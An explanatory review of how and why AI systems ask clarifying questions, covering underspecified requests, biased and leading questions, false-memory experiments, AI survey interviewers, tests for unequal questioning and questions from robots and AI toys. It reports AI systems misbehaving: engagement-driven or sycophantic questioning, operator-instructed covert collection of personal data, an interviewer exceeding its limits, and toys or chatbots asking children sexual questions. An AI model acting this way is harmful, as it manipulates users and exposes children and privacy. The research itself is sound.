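# The Risks of Clarifying Questions Asked by AI Systems

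## What are clarifying questions, and why do AI systems ask them?

A clarifying question is one an AI system asks to learn what its user wants or needs before it answers or acts. Suppose someone tells an assistant with access to their computer, "clean up my desktop". An assistant that guesses that "clean" means "empty" might delete every file on it, while one that asks, "Should I delete files, or sort them into folders?" would learn that the user wanted folders. OpenAI (2025) uses the deleted files as an example of a misunderstood task in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The document advises models to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate", which leaves much open to interpretation.

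"Clean up my desktop" is an underspecified request, meaning that it leaves out something the system needs to do what the user wants. Such requests are common, and they often look complete to the person making them. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) ran a classifier over several standard sets of test questions for language models and found that between 16% and more than 50% of the questions had no single interpretation without further context. The question in their title, for example, doesn't specify the championship or the year. Models did significantly worse on these underspecified questions, but their scores rose when the researchers added the missing context and kept the correct answers the same.

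The desktop example also illustrates the other basic terms. Elicitation means getting information from a person by asking for it, directly or indirectly, so every clarifying question is a small instance of it. A leading question is one whose wording suggests or presupposes a particular answer, such as "You won't be needing these old screenshots, will you?" User burden is the time, effort and attention that answering questions takes, and the annoyance it causes, as when the assistant asks about two hundred files one at a time. Personal information is information about an identified or identifiable person, which the assistant requests when it asks, "Who is the man in these photos?" Sensitive information is personal information whose exposure can do serious harm, such as information about health, finances, sexuality, religion or immigration status. A question about a folder of hospital letters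 touches on sensitive information.

### How a language model comes to ask

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Developers turn the model into an assistant by training it on example conversations, and it picks up the habits of the replies in them, including asking questions. In OASST1, a public collection of such conversations, human volunteers wrote the assistant's side. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) counted 3,116 genuine questions to the user in this collection in *What Makes a Question Curious?*

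Developers can also create the examples artificially. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a method for image generation. It splits a very detailed description of a picture into single details, deletes some of them, and rewrites the rest as something a person might type, such as a request for a family having breakfast. A simulated user who has the full description then answers the model's questions, such as what the family is eating. Models trained this way became substantially better at getting the missing information, and the improvement carried over to human users.

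In the next stage of training, people, or other models standing in for them, score alternative replies, and the model is trained to produce more replies like the high-scoring ones. Participants in a survey by Borah and colleagues mostly preferred getting a direct answer to being asked a clarifying question, and raters with the same preference would train a model to guess. This may partly explain why models often don't ask, a pattern that several groups have observed. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it, and Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models often commit to one reading of an underspecified request and give a confidently wrong answer. When told to ask, the models asked about every request, or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The researchers therefore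 added two rewards to training. One gives credit for a question when the user's reply makes the correct answer more probable, and the other is a reward or penalty that depends on whether the request was ambiguous.

The last influence is the system prompt, the standing instructions that whoever deploys a chatbot gives it, usually unseen by the user. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is unusual in publishing some of its system prompts, though Anthropic's *System prompts* includes only one of the several versions of the current prompt in use. In a 2025 version, also published there, Anthropic told Claude to avoid asking more than one question per response and to do its best with an ambiguous query before asking about it. The corresponding sentence in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) keeps only the second instruction.

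Small changes of this sort can have large effects. In a pilot on 80 user messages, Borah and colleagues compared two instructions to the model gpt-5-mini, one to answer directly and the other to ask questions when needed. The share of replies containing a question was 7.5% with the first instruction and 96.2% with the second. They had chosen messages where a question might have helped, so some of the increase is probably welcome, but the words "when needed" seem to have done little to limit the questions.

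### Where people meet these questions

Programmers get clarifying questions from coding agents, which write and run software on a user's behalf. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and that its agent, Claude Code, asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of half a million turns, when the agent stopped on its own, it did so 35% of the time to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 12% to request missing credentials or access.

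*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, a share these outside researchers call much lower than Anthropic's. Users corrected the agent far more often than it asked for clarification, interrupting it or pushing back on about half of their prompts. These developers are early adopters and may not be typical.

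OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a tool that asks shoppers clarifying questions before searching the internet for products. It asks about budget, preferences, features and who the product is for, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Shopping Research tool for personalized product discovery* (2025). General chat assistants also ask clarifying questions when people bring them medical worries.

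### What kinds of questions AI systems ask

AI assistants also ask questions for purposes other than clarification. Borah and colleagues sorted assistants' questions by their function in a conversation. They focused mainly on what they call curiosity questions, which invite the user to explore or examine a subject. They use "curiosity" to describe only observable behaviour and don't attribute any inner state to the model.

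| Class | What the question does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context request | Asks for information missing from the task | "What topic should this be about?" |
| Clarification repair | Resolves unclear wording | "What do you mean by X?" |
| Task management | Settles format, length, tone or tools | "What format should I use?" |
| Engagement maintenance | Keeps the conversation going | "Would you like me to continue?" |
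| Curiosity | Explores causes, assumptions, alternatives or other viewpoints | "What assumptions are you making?" |
| Privacy probing | Seeks sensitive information in an intrusive or unsafe way | "Can you share personal details?" |
| Leading or steering | Pushes towards an answer, belief, action or disclosure | "Isn't this clearly best?" |

Context requests, clarification repair and task management are all clarifying questions as defined above. A curiosity question may also be one if the answer changes what the system does next. Engagement maintenance mostly does not qualify, though it still takes up the user's attention.

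The researchers measured how often each class occurs in four public sets of conversations: WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareGPT and the human-written OASST1. They used simple rules to extract sentences that looked like questions. They then had gpt-5-mini judge each one, using the user's previous message and the assistant's full reply as context, to remove false positives and label the rest. Many candidates were false positives (about a third in WildChat), because a question mark in a chat log often belongs to a quiz, a template or a character in a story.

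| Dataset | Candidate questions | Genuine questions | Curiosity questions | Curiosity share of genuine questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 75,543 | 50,989 | 19,755 | 39% |
| OASST1 | 3,704 | 3,116 | 876 | 28% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 202,552 | 159,918 | 33,938 | 21% |
| ShareGPT | 28,110 | 21,462 | 6,190 | 29% |

Curiosity questions made up 17% to 26% of all the candidate questions in Borah and colleagues' study, including false positives. They call curiosity questions rare on that basis, but the share is higher among genuine questions and varies with the subject. In WildChat, it was 58.7% after health or medical messages. Most of the remaining questions were practical or served to keep the conversation going, and context requests and engagement maintenance were among the largest classes in WildChat.

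The two problem classes, privacy probing and steering, matter most for the risks of asking, but the evidence on them is the weakest. The table of counts separates out only curiosity questions, so it gives no rate for either class. Three people checked the judge's labels on 260 questions and agreed with it 87% of the time on whether a question was genuine and 92% of the time on whether it was a curiosity question. But their form had no category for privacy probing or steering, only a notes field where they could remark that a question was sensitive or leading, and they disagreed with the judge mainly over sensitive, leading or confusing questions. The judge also had to give each question a single label, so the counts miss any overlap between categories. For example, a request for someone's medical history before advice about a drug is both a context request and a request for sensitive information.

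The logs are also old by the standards of late 2026. The models in them include GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the first two generations of Claude, and small open models such as Vicuna. Even among these, the mix of questions varied widely. Curiosity questions made up 54% of GPT-4's classified questions and 20% of those from the smallest Llama 2 chat model. Borah and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models, since they had different users and tasks. Still, the variation suggests that the rates would not carry over to a current assistant.

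### What asking gains

Asking can help a great deal when a request leaves out a lot. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 programming tasks from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. A coding agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, played by another model with the complete requirements. The agent then had to write the software without further help, and a task counted as a success only if the software passed every test.

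The researchers tested two models under three conditions. Without asking questions, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks and GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%. With questions, they completed 49% and 39%. When they received the complete requirements at the start, they completed 75% and 71%. Asking questions therefore closed somewhat more than half of the gap in completion rates between incomplete and complete requests.

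The gain may be smaller in ordinary use. The simulated client was always available and patient, and a supervising model checked its replies for accuracy before the agent saw them. The agent could ask any number of questions. Some of the information it needed was technical, such as how the tests would start the program and what output they required, so an agent that could not ask might fail for reasons a real client would hardly notice. Questions also take effort for a human to answer, and *Asking What Matters* (2026), on clarification in software engineering, notes that excess questions can waste that effort without improving the outcome. Still, these factors probably don't explain the whole rise from 6% to 49%, and any proposal to make AI systems ask less has to address it.

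### Three origins of harm

Harmful questions can come from error, incentives or design, and the cause may not be clear from the wording alone. For example, a user might want a present for a four-year-old niece, and the assistant asks for the girl's full name and date of birth, neither of which it needs.

An AI system may ask for unnecessary personal details by mistake. The model was trained on many forms and sales conversations that ask for names and birthdays, and it repeats those questions although nobody benefits. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions and may not stop at the right moments. One remedy is dataset filtering, which here means removing biased or intrusive questions and private details from the model's training data.

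A question may also come from an incentive. If a developer trains a system on a score that rises when users send more messages, or when the system learns more about them, the model will learn to ask whatever raises the score, even if no one told it to collect details such as birthdays. Borah and colleagues warn against using their work to prolong conversations for the sake of engagement. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", and the Anthropic prompt tells Claude not to try to elicit another turn from a user who is ready to stop. These statements of intent don't show whether the training rewards match them. Filtering the training examples will not help much if the reward teaches the model to ask the questions again.

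Finally, a chatbot may ask for the niece's birthday because its operator wants that information. Anyone who deploys a chatbot can write a system prompt that tells it to collect personal information while appearing to help, and researchers have built such chatbots to measure how much people disclose. Because these questions serve the operator's purpose, training the chatbot to follow the operator's wishes more closely would only make them more effective. The check has to come from someone other than the operator. It could be human oversight, meaning people who review, approve, audit or stop what the system does. It could also be a legal rule such as data minimisation, under which an operator may collect only the personal information needed for a stated purpose. Under that rule, the operator could ask for the niece's age, which helps to choose the present, but not her full name or date of birth.

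## How can an AI system's questions be biased?

A question is biased if it pushes people towards an answer they wouldn't otherwise have given, or if it serves some users worse than others. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her plan an anniversary dinner. Its questions may all be relevant and still be biased in their wording, in their assumptions about her, or in the answers they let her choose from. The chatbot may also ask her things that it wouldn't ask someone else.

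### Four forms of bias

The wording of a question can suggest an answer. If the chatbot asks, "You'd like somewhere quiet and romantic, wouldn't you?", the woman may reply, "I suppose so," even though she was thinking of the noisy pizzeria where she met her partner. If it instead asked, "What kind of place do you have in mind?", she would probably mention the pizzeria.

A question can also presuppose something about the user. When a chatbot recommending restaurants asks, "What does your husband like to eat?", a woman married to another woman can reply, "My wife likes Thai food," which discloses her sexuality, or she can leave the mistake uncorrected. Similarly, "What are you cooking for Christmas?" presupposes a religion, and "Which of your cars will you take?" presupposes a certain income.

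Answer options can leave people out. If a chatbot asks a vegetarian couple, "Would you both prefer steak, chicken or fish?", none of the options suits them. They can type, "None of those, we don't eat meat or fish," but if the chatbot shows the options as buttons, they may have to pick a wrong one.

With unequal questioning, a chatbot asks some groups more questions, or more suspicious ones, about the same request. For example, Emily writes, "Help me plan an anniversary dinner," and the chatbot asks which part of town she prefers. When Aisha sends the same message, the chatbot asks whether she can afford the deposit. Neither woman can tell that they were treated differently, because each sees only her own conversation.

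A chatbot that never asks doesn't escape these problems, since it may silently guess that the partner is a man.

### Where the biases come from

Some biases probably come from the questions in the training data. *YIELD* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) contains 2,281 conversations between people, collected to train systems that question someone on an institution's behalf. These include 1,383 oral histories and 621 court proceedings, which supply about 42% of the turns. Judges often ask lawyers pointed questions to test an argument, which is reasonable in court but could be leading if a chatbot did the same to a customer. One measure in *YIELD* scores a model on how well it predicts what the human interviewer said next, so learning the interviewers' leading questions would improve a model's score. Questions from web forums and search logs could also pass on assumptions. If most posts about anniversaries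 on a forum mention a spouse of the opposite sex, a model trained on them may learn to ask women about husbands. Filtering the dataset before training could remove some of these questions.

The people who write and score training examples add their own assumptions. Annotators who all eat meat could write a question offering "steak, chicken or fish" without noticing that it lacks a vegetarian option, and reviewers with the same habits would approve it. Borah and colleagues caution that judgements of which questions are useful or intrusive may vary between demographic and cultural groups.

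Training on people's preferences may encourage leading questions in particular. Borah and colleagues point to evidence that such training can make models sycophantic, telling users what they seem to want to hear. A sycophantic question invites the user to confirm an opinion they already seem to hold, as in "So your sister was being unreasonable?"

Unequal questioning may also come from a user profile, the notes some assistants keep from one conversation to the next. If Aisha once asked for cheap flights, the assistant may ask about her budget every time she plans an evening out. Profiles can also make questions unnecessary, for example by recording that a user is vegetarian. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments below measured the effects of questions or differences in answers, and none traced a biased question to its source.

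### What leading questions do to memory

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. One group then went straight to a memory test. The other three groups first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

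The three groups got the same questions in different ways. One filled in an online survey, another answered a chatbot that followed a fixed script, and the third talked to a chatbot that used a language model to comment on each answer. The researchers had instructed the language-model chatbot to agree with the participant. When someone said yes to the camera question, it praised their attention to detail and elaborated on the car. The table gives the average share of the five false details that participants remembered as real.

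| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed with answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The misleading questions alone doubled the rate of false memories, even on a plain survey form. The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey, so the chat format may matter little. A chatbot that also agreed with people raised the rate by roughly another ten percentage points. People who had talked to the agreeing chatbot were also more confident in their false memories than people who had never seen the misleading questions, both on the day and a week later. The gap in false memories between these two groups shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16 over that week, because the group that had not seen the misleading questions began to misremember more.

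Chan and colleagues wrote the misleading questions themselves, so their experiment measures the harm of a leading question, not how often an AI system would ask one unprompted. The same limit applies to the follow-up study, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), which had 180 participants. It tested misinformation slipped into a conversation, which need not take the form of a question, and found that the misleading chatbot produced significantly more false recollection than a misleading written summary.

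Questions from a chatbot can also protect memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam built a chatbot that takes a witness's first account with a short, systematic set of questions, and reported better recall in later interviews. The danger in Chan and colleagues' experiment therefore seems to come from the false details and the praise rather than from a machine asking the questions.

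### Whether AI interviewers lead people

Survey researchers have started to use chatbots as interviewers, and their experiments provide most of the evidence on AI systems that write their own questions. Like an assistant clarifying a task, an interviewer recording someone's views has to follow up on vague answers without suggesting what the answer should be.

Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, randomly assigned 2,243 Americans to different versions of a survey on immigration and tariffs. They instructed the AI interviewer not to ask leading questions. People who talked to it before giving their opinion on a seven-point scale were 0.35 points more favourable towards letting undocumented immigrants stay, while opinions on tariffs did not shift. Other participants gave an opinion first and then explained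 it to the interviewer. When they answered the same item again later in the survey, the share who changed their answer was higher than in a group that got no follow-up, by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 on tariffs. Their answers also became slightly more extreme.

These shifts don't prove that the interviewer's wording was biased. A fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?", had a similar but less certain effect on extremity, so some of the change probably comes from having to give reasons at all. The interviewer also had instructions to find out whether people were open to counter-arguments, and even a neutral question about that could unsettle an opinion. But the interviewer sometimes exceeded its limit of three follow-up questions, and it may also have broken the rule against leading questions. Austin and colleagues did not report how many leading questions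 it asked.

There is stronger evidence that people accept the answers a chatbot offers them. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,800 people in July 2024. In one version, a chatbot sorted each person's free-text answer into a category, such as a political issue or an occupation, and asked whether it had understood correctly. Respondents confirmed 92% to 96% of the chatbot's categories, depending on the topic, but human coders who read a sample of the answers agreed with only 61% to 91%.

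Some of that gap may exist because people know what they meant better than a coder does. But respondents chose "None of the above" less than 5% of the time, while the coders applied it to 10–40% of answers, depending on the topic. Barari and colleagues attribute the difference to acquiescence, the tendency to say yes to whatever a questioner proposes. Asking "Did you mean X?" is therefore a weak check on whether the system has understood. The chatbot ran on a descendant of GPT-3, and a current model would probably choose better labels, but people would be just as inclined to say yes to a bad one.

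A list of options can also force a person to make a distinction they hadn't made. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, describes how an AI interviewer can press a respondent who says only "Liberal" to choose between "Somewhat Liberal" and "Very Liberal". According to the review, research on the quality of AI follow-up questions is inconclusive.

Few researchers have examined the questions themselves. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 students to a human or an AI interviewer and told both kinds of interviewer to avoid leading questions. They measured the length, detail and relevance of the answers but not whether the interviewers followed this instruction. The AI interviewer asked more than twice as many questions per interview, which gave it more chances to ask leading ones.

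Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, had two AI systems interview 70 workers about their use of AI, and asked experts in qualitative or human-centred research to assess interview transcripts. The experts found the paper's own system, also called SparkMe, more responsive and better at probing than the other. An interviewer can have both strengths and still ask leading questions.

An example in *SparkMe* shows how subtle a leading question can be. The system plans ahead by simulating the answers it might get. Before one question to a lawyer played by another model, it predicted that the lawyer would describe using AI to "stress-test my own assumptions". It then asked how the lawyer designs conversations with AI, if one thinks of AI as "a kind of 'stress test'". The lawyer replied, "I treat AI as a deliberate stress test for my own reasoning". The phrase may have come up earlier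 in the interview, but it looks as though the system put its own prediction into the question and then treated the lawyer's repetition of it as a finding. An audit that searches for phrases like "Don't you agree?" would miss this kind of leading question.

### Presuppositions and unequal questioning

The evidence for the other two forms of bias is about AI systems' answers rather than their questions. A short search found no experiments on whether follow-up questions vary with a patient's or job applicant's identity, though some may exist.

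Human interviewers have raised concerns about bias in AI-generated questions. In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026), participants led interviews while a co-interviewer voiced follow-up questions, and learned only afterwards that GPT-4o had written them. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) lists harmful or discriminatory phrasing among the participants' worries. These worries do not show how often such phrasing occurs, and the interviewee in these sessions was a researcher playing a role.

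Models sometimes make assumptions about users in their answers. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) examined 50 replies to mental health messages that didn't state the user's sexual identity. In one reply, the model assumed an identity and wrote about that instead of the user's question about hearing voices and medication. One reply in 50 is too few to estimate a rate, but the model could as easily have made the same assumption in a question.

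Unequal answers are better documented than biased questions. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills but different signs of gender and ethnicity. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1% to 3%. In medicine, Kondrup and Imouza (2025), in *Dr. Bias*, found that models gave Indigenous and intersex patients advice that was harder to read. *Calibrated?* (2026) reports that models answered medical questions less accurately when a sentence about the patient's sexual orientation or religion was added. In one case, accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points.

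A model that estimates salaries differently for Emily and Ryan probably also asks them different questions sometimes. But the bias in its questions could differ in size, or even direction, from the bias in its answers. A model might compensate for uncertainty about an unfamiliar patient by asking more questions, which could lead to better advice or just give the patient more to answer.

### How to test for unequal questioning

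The usual test for unequal answers also works for questions. A tester writes two versions of a request that differ only in an identity cue, such as a name, a pronoun or a stated religion. The tester sends each version to the system many times, because replies to the same request vary, and repeats the procedure with many different requests.

The simplest thing to compare is the number of questions. For each request, the tester takes the average number of questions in replies to one version and subtracts the average for the other. The gap is the average of these differences over all the requests. The tester then splits the replies to a single version into two batches and calculates the gap between them to see how large a gap chance alone produces. If replies to Aisha average 1.4 questions and replies to Emily average 0.9, while two batches of replies to Emily differ by 0.05, the system is treating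 the two names differently.

As well as counting the questions, the tester should sort them by topic and have people rate their tone, for example from friendly to suspicious, without knowing which version each question came from. Counts alone are not enough, since two patients with back pain might each get one question, but one might be asked "How long has it hurt?" and the other "Have you misused painkillers before?" Sorting and rating matter most for systems told to keep to one question per reply, as Claude was in 2025. The test should use the system prompt that real users will get, because a system prompt can change how often a model asks questions.

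Some differences in the questions people are asked are justified. The counselling experts in *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) considered age and reproductive history useful for deciding what to ask next, but not for concluding how a patient feels. One expert regarded repeated abortions as a possible sign of a violent partner and would ask about the relationship. The experts were more cautious about broad categories such as race. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) offers one scale for how much a pair of replies differs and another for whether the request gave any reason to treat the groups differently. Raters could apply the same scales to questions.

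The choice of cue affects the result. A name can signal education, income and citizenship as well as ethnicity, so any of these may explain a difference between the results for Emily and Aisha. Keita and colleagues' résumés also described men and women in different words, such as "decisive" and "empathetic". In a smaller experiment that used the same descriptions for both, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimated salary in only four of eight cases. To test the effect of memory, a tester can keep the request and the name fixed and change only the stored profile.

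Testers can also mistake chance differences for bias. Twelve versions of a request make 66 pairs, and comparing the number, topic and tone of the system's questions for each pair gives 198 comparisons. Even if the system treated everyone alike, about ten of these would look significant at the usual 5% threshold. Testers can correct for this statistically, and they can name the comparison they care about beforehand, using evidence on human behaviour to help them choose. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a review that found undertreatment of pain among racial and ethnic minorities, so a tester could predict that a medical chatbot will question these patients' reports of pain more.

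Longer conversations are harder to compare because each answer changes what the system asks next. One solution is to script the user's replies so that both versions give the same facts in the same words. But this test would miss a bias that appears when users depart from the script, such as when a patient gets annoyed at the first suspicious question and answers curtly.

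## When is a clarifying question inappropriate?

A clarifying question can be unbiased and still be wrong to ask. When someone orders a robot to hit a colleague, the robot shouldn't ask which colleague, because it shouldn't hit anyone. A talking toy shouldn't ask a child about sex, even in neutral wording. An employer shouldn't ask a job applicant whether she is pregnant, though her doctor may have good reason to.

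### Questions about harmful requests

Suppose a person tells a robot to punch "the student" while two students are in the room, and the robot asks, "Do you mean Alice or Bob?" In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Jackson and Williams (2022) argue that this question implies a willingness to punch one of them. If the person answers "Alice" and the robot then refuses, it still hasn't ruled out punching Bob.

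Their explanation draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed in 1975 that people in a conversation assume that everyone is cooperating and following certain maxims. Under the maxim of relation, speakers say or ask only what is relevant at that point. Under the maxim of quantity, they give or request as much information as the exchange needs, and no more. A robot that would refuse to punch anyone has no use for the name, so its question would break both maxims. But the listener assumes that the robot is following them and looks for a reason the name would matter, the obvious one being that the robot will punch somebody and needs to know whom.

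The robot may well have a rule against violence, but Jackson and Williams trace the mistake to the order of the steps in robot software. The software turned speech into text, identified the action the speaker wanted, and then looked for the people or objects mentioned. If two fitted the description, it immediately asked which one the speaker meant. It checked whether the action was forbidden only after the speaker had answered.

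Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, tested whether people draw the wrong conclusion from such a question. They recruited 47 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Participants imagined a robot with some basic ethical training standing in front of two important laboratory computers, and answered three questions about the robot destroying one of them. They then imagined telling it, "Destroy the computer," and hearing it ask whether they meant the left one or the right one. Afterward, they answered the three questions again.

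| Average rating, from 1 (no) to 7 (yes) | Before the robot's question | After it | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying a computer would be permissible | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1,069 |
| The robot would think it permissible | 3.1 | 4.6 | 1,319 |
| The robot would obey the order | 4.1 | 5.2 | 1,099 |

Here, a Bayes factor of 1,069 means that the answers were 1,069 times more probable if ratings really rose than if they didn't. Researchers usually treat anything above 100 as extreme evidence, but a Bayes factor doesn't measure the size of an effect. Participants' own ratings of destroying a computer rose by about a point and a half and ended just below the middle of the scale. Individual answers varied widely, so some people probably came to find it acceptable while others still thought it wrong.

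This study had no comparison group, and people may change a rating because someone asks for it twice. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, repeated the study with 60 new participants. About half read the same exchange about destroying a computer, and the others read one in which the person said "Inspect the computer" and the robot asked which computer. Ratings rose markedly more in the first group, with a Bayes factor of 9,398 for what participants believed the robot would think permissible and 107 for what they themselves thought permissible. The rise therefore doesn't come from repeating the questionnaire or from hearing a robot ask for clarification about anything at all.

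*Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) replaced the written descriptions with videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot. An opening video established that one of two computers had been running a colleague's experiment all night. Half of the 58 participants then watched a person ask Pepper to inspect "the computer", and the other half watched the person ask it to knock the computer over. In both videos, Pepper asked whether the person meant the left computer or the right one. On both questions, the "knock over" group's ratings rose by about one standard deviation more than the "inspect" group's, a large effect by the usual conventions. With only 29 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 1.6 standard deviations.

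These comparisons have a flaw, which Jackson and Williams acknowledge. The two groups heard different orders from the human as well as different questions from the robot. Someone who watches a researcher calmly ask a robot to knock over a computer may conclude that the computer is broken, or that nobody minds, whatever the robot replies. Isolating the effect of the question requires keeping the order the same while varying the robot's reply. Jackson and Williams came closer to this in their later test of a remedy.

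### Checking before asking

The remedy is to check each possible meaning of an order before the robot says anything. The robot's software makes a temporary copy of its information about the world and simulates each meaning in that copy. A meaning passes if the robot could carry it out without a forbidden action or result. If a meaning fails, the software records why. The number of meanings that pass determines what the robot says next.

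Jackson and Williams demonstrated the method with a simulated robot facing two notebooks, a plastic vase and a fragile vase. They forbade the robot from destroying anything or fetching the fragile vase.

| Order | Meanings that pass | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| "Get the notebook" | Both notebooks | Asks whether the person wants the green one or the red one |
| "Get the vase" | The plastic vase only | States that it assumes the plastic vase, explains why it can't get the other, and fetches it |
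| "Destroy the notebook" | None | Explains that it can't destroy either notebook, and waits |

The robot never mentions a forbidden option as though it were available. It also asks less often, since it doesn't ask when only one meaning is allowed. That saves time for a person who wanted the plastic vase. The robot can be wrong to assume that the person meant the allowed option, for example if there is a third vase that it can't see, but it has at least checked that its next action is allowed. Jackson and Williams suggest asking for confirmation where a wrong guess would have serious consequences. They also doubt that the robot should assume the only allowed meaning when there are dozens of forbidden ones.

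In an evaluation of the method, 80 people each watched one of two videos. In both, a man alone in an office with the robot Pepper says he deserves a bonus and asks it to steal the cash box. In one video, Pepper asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it says it can't steal either box because stealing is forbidden. Viewers found the refusal more appropriate than the question (Bayes factor 7,691), and those who saw the refusal thought the robot more intelligent (798). They were also less likely to think the robot would consider the theft permissible (12,924) or to consider it permissible themselves (18.7).

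Since the man's request was identical in both videos, the differences must come from the robot's reply. There is fairly strong evidence that the reply changed people's own view of stealing, and much stronger evidence that it changed their view of the robot. The question may have made theft seem more acceptable, or the refusal may have reminded people that theft is wrong. It is unclear which, because no third group saw the request without a reply. The video with the question also stopped before Pepper would have refused to steal the chosen box. Jackson and Williams expect that showing that refusal would have reduced the differences without removing them.

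Participants in all four experiments read or watched a short scene and filled in a form. Nobody measured whether they behaved differently afterwards or how long the change lasted. The experiments all came from one laboratory and used scripted robots. In 2019, Jackson and Williams wrote that it was unknown whether the effect would arise with assistants such as Siri, and no one seems to have published a test with a language model.

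A chatbot doesn't have to ask a clarifying question before it checks for harm, since it can refuse and ask in the same reply, but its questions can still mislead. If a man writes, "Help me get into my girlfriend's phone," and the chatbot asks, "Is it an iPhone or an Android?", he will reasonably expect help with either. But the chatbot may not be able to check the request before asking anything, as the robot could with its list of forbidden actions, because the girlfriend may have forgotten her passcode and asked him for help. The chatbot could ask, "Does she know you're doing this?" He may lie, but the question doesn't imply that the chatbot will help, and the answer bears on whether it should. A question about whether a request is acceptable should come before any question about how to carry it out.

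Jackson and Williams also cite earlier work in which people liked a robot less when the tone of its refusal didn't match the seriousness of the request. Their method has trouble with very vague orders such as "Take the thing to the place", which could have hundreds of meanings, too many to simulate or list. For these, they suggest offering two or three likely meanings that have passed the check and adding "or did you mean something else?"

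### Intimate questions, and questions to children

Some questions are inappropriate because of who has to answer them. An adult who consults a sexual health service expects questions about sex, and the service may need the answers, but a child playing with a toy doesn't expect such questions, and no answer would make the toy work better.

The best-supported incident involves Kumma, a chatbot teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. In November 2025, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of AI toys in which its researchers had mentioned "kink" to the chatbots. Kumma went into detail and then asked about the user's own sexual preferences, according to an AFP report in The Star, *AI teddy back on the market* (2025). FoloToy's chief executive confirmed to CNN that the company had withdrawn the bear and its other AI toys, as CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy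 bear suspended* (2025) reported. OpenAI said it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025).

The test doesn't show that Kumma would have raised the subject with a child. The testers were adults who brought up the topic themselves and acknowledged that children would be unlikely to use the same word. But the bear then gave information unsuitable for a child and asked for an intimate disclosure. Such a question invites further conversation and could teach a child that being asked is normal. By the end of the month, Kumma was back on sale with a chatbot from a platform owned by ByteDance, the Chinese technology company.

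In December 2025, two US senators wrote to toy makers about the Kumma findings. Their letter, which Senator Blackburn's office published in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Press Toy Makers on AI-Powered Toys Exposing Children* (2025), objected that many AI toys rely on systems whose own developers consider them unsuitable for children under 13. A general chatbot talks mostly to adults, and a toy built on one will ask children follow-up questions suited to adults unless the toy maker prevents it.

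A second widely reported case is less certain. In October 2025, Farah Nasser, a former broadcaster in Toronto, told CBC News that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had asked her 12-year-old son, "Why don't you send me some nudes?" while he was discussing soccer with it in the family's Tesla. MobileSyrup's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI reportedly asked Toronto boy to send nudes* (2025) reports that she had switched on neither the setting for adult content nor the children's mode.

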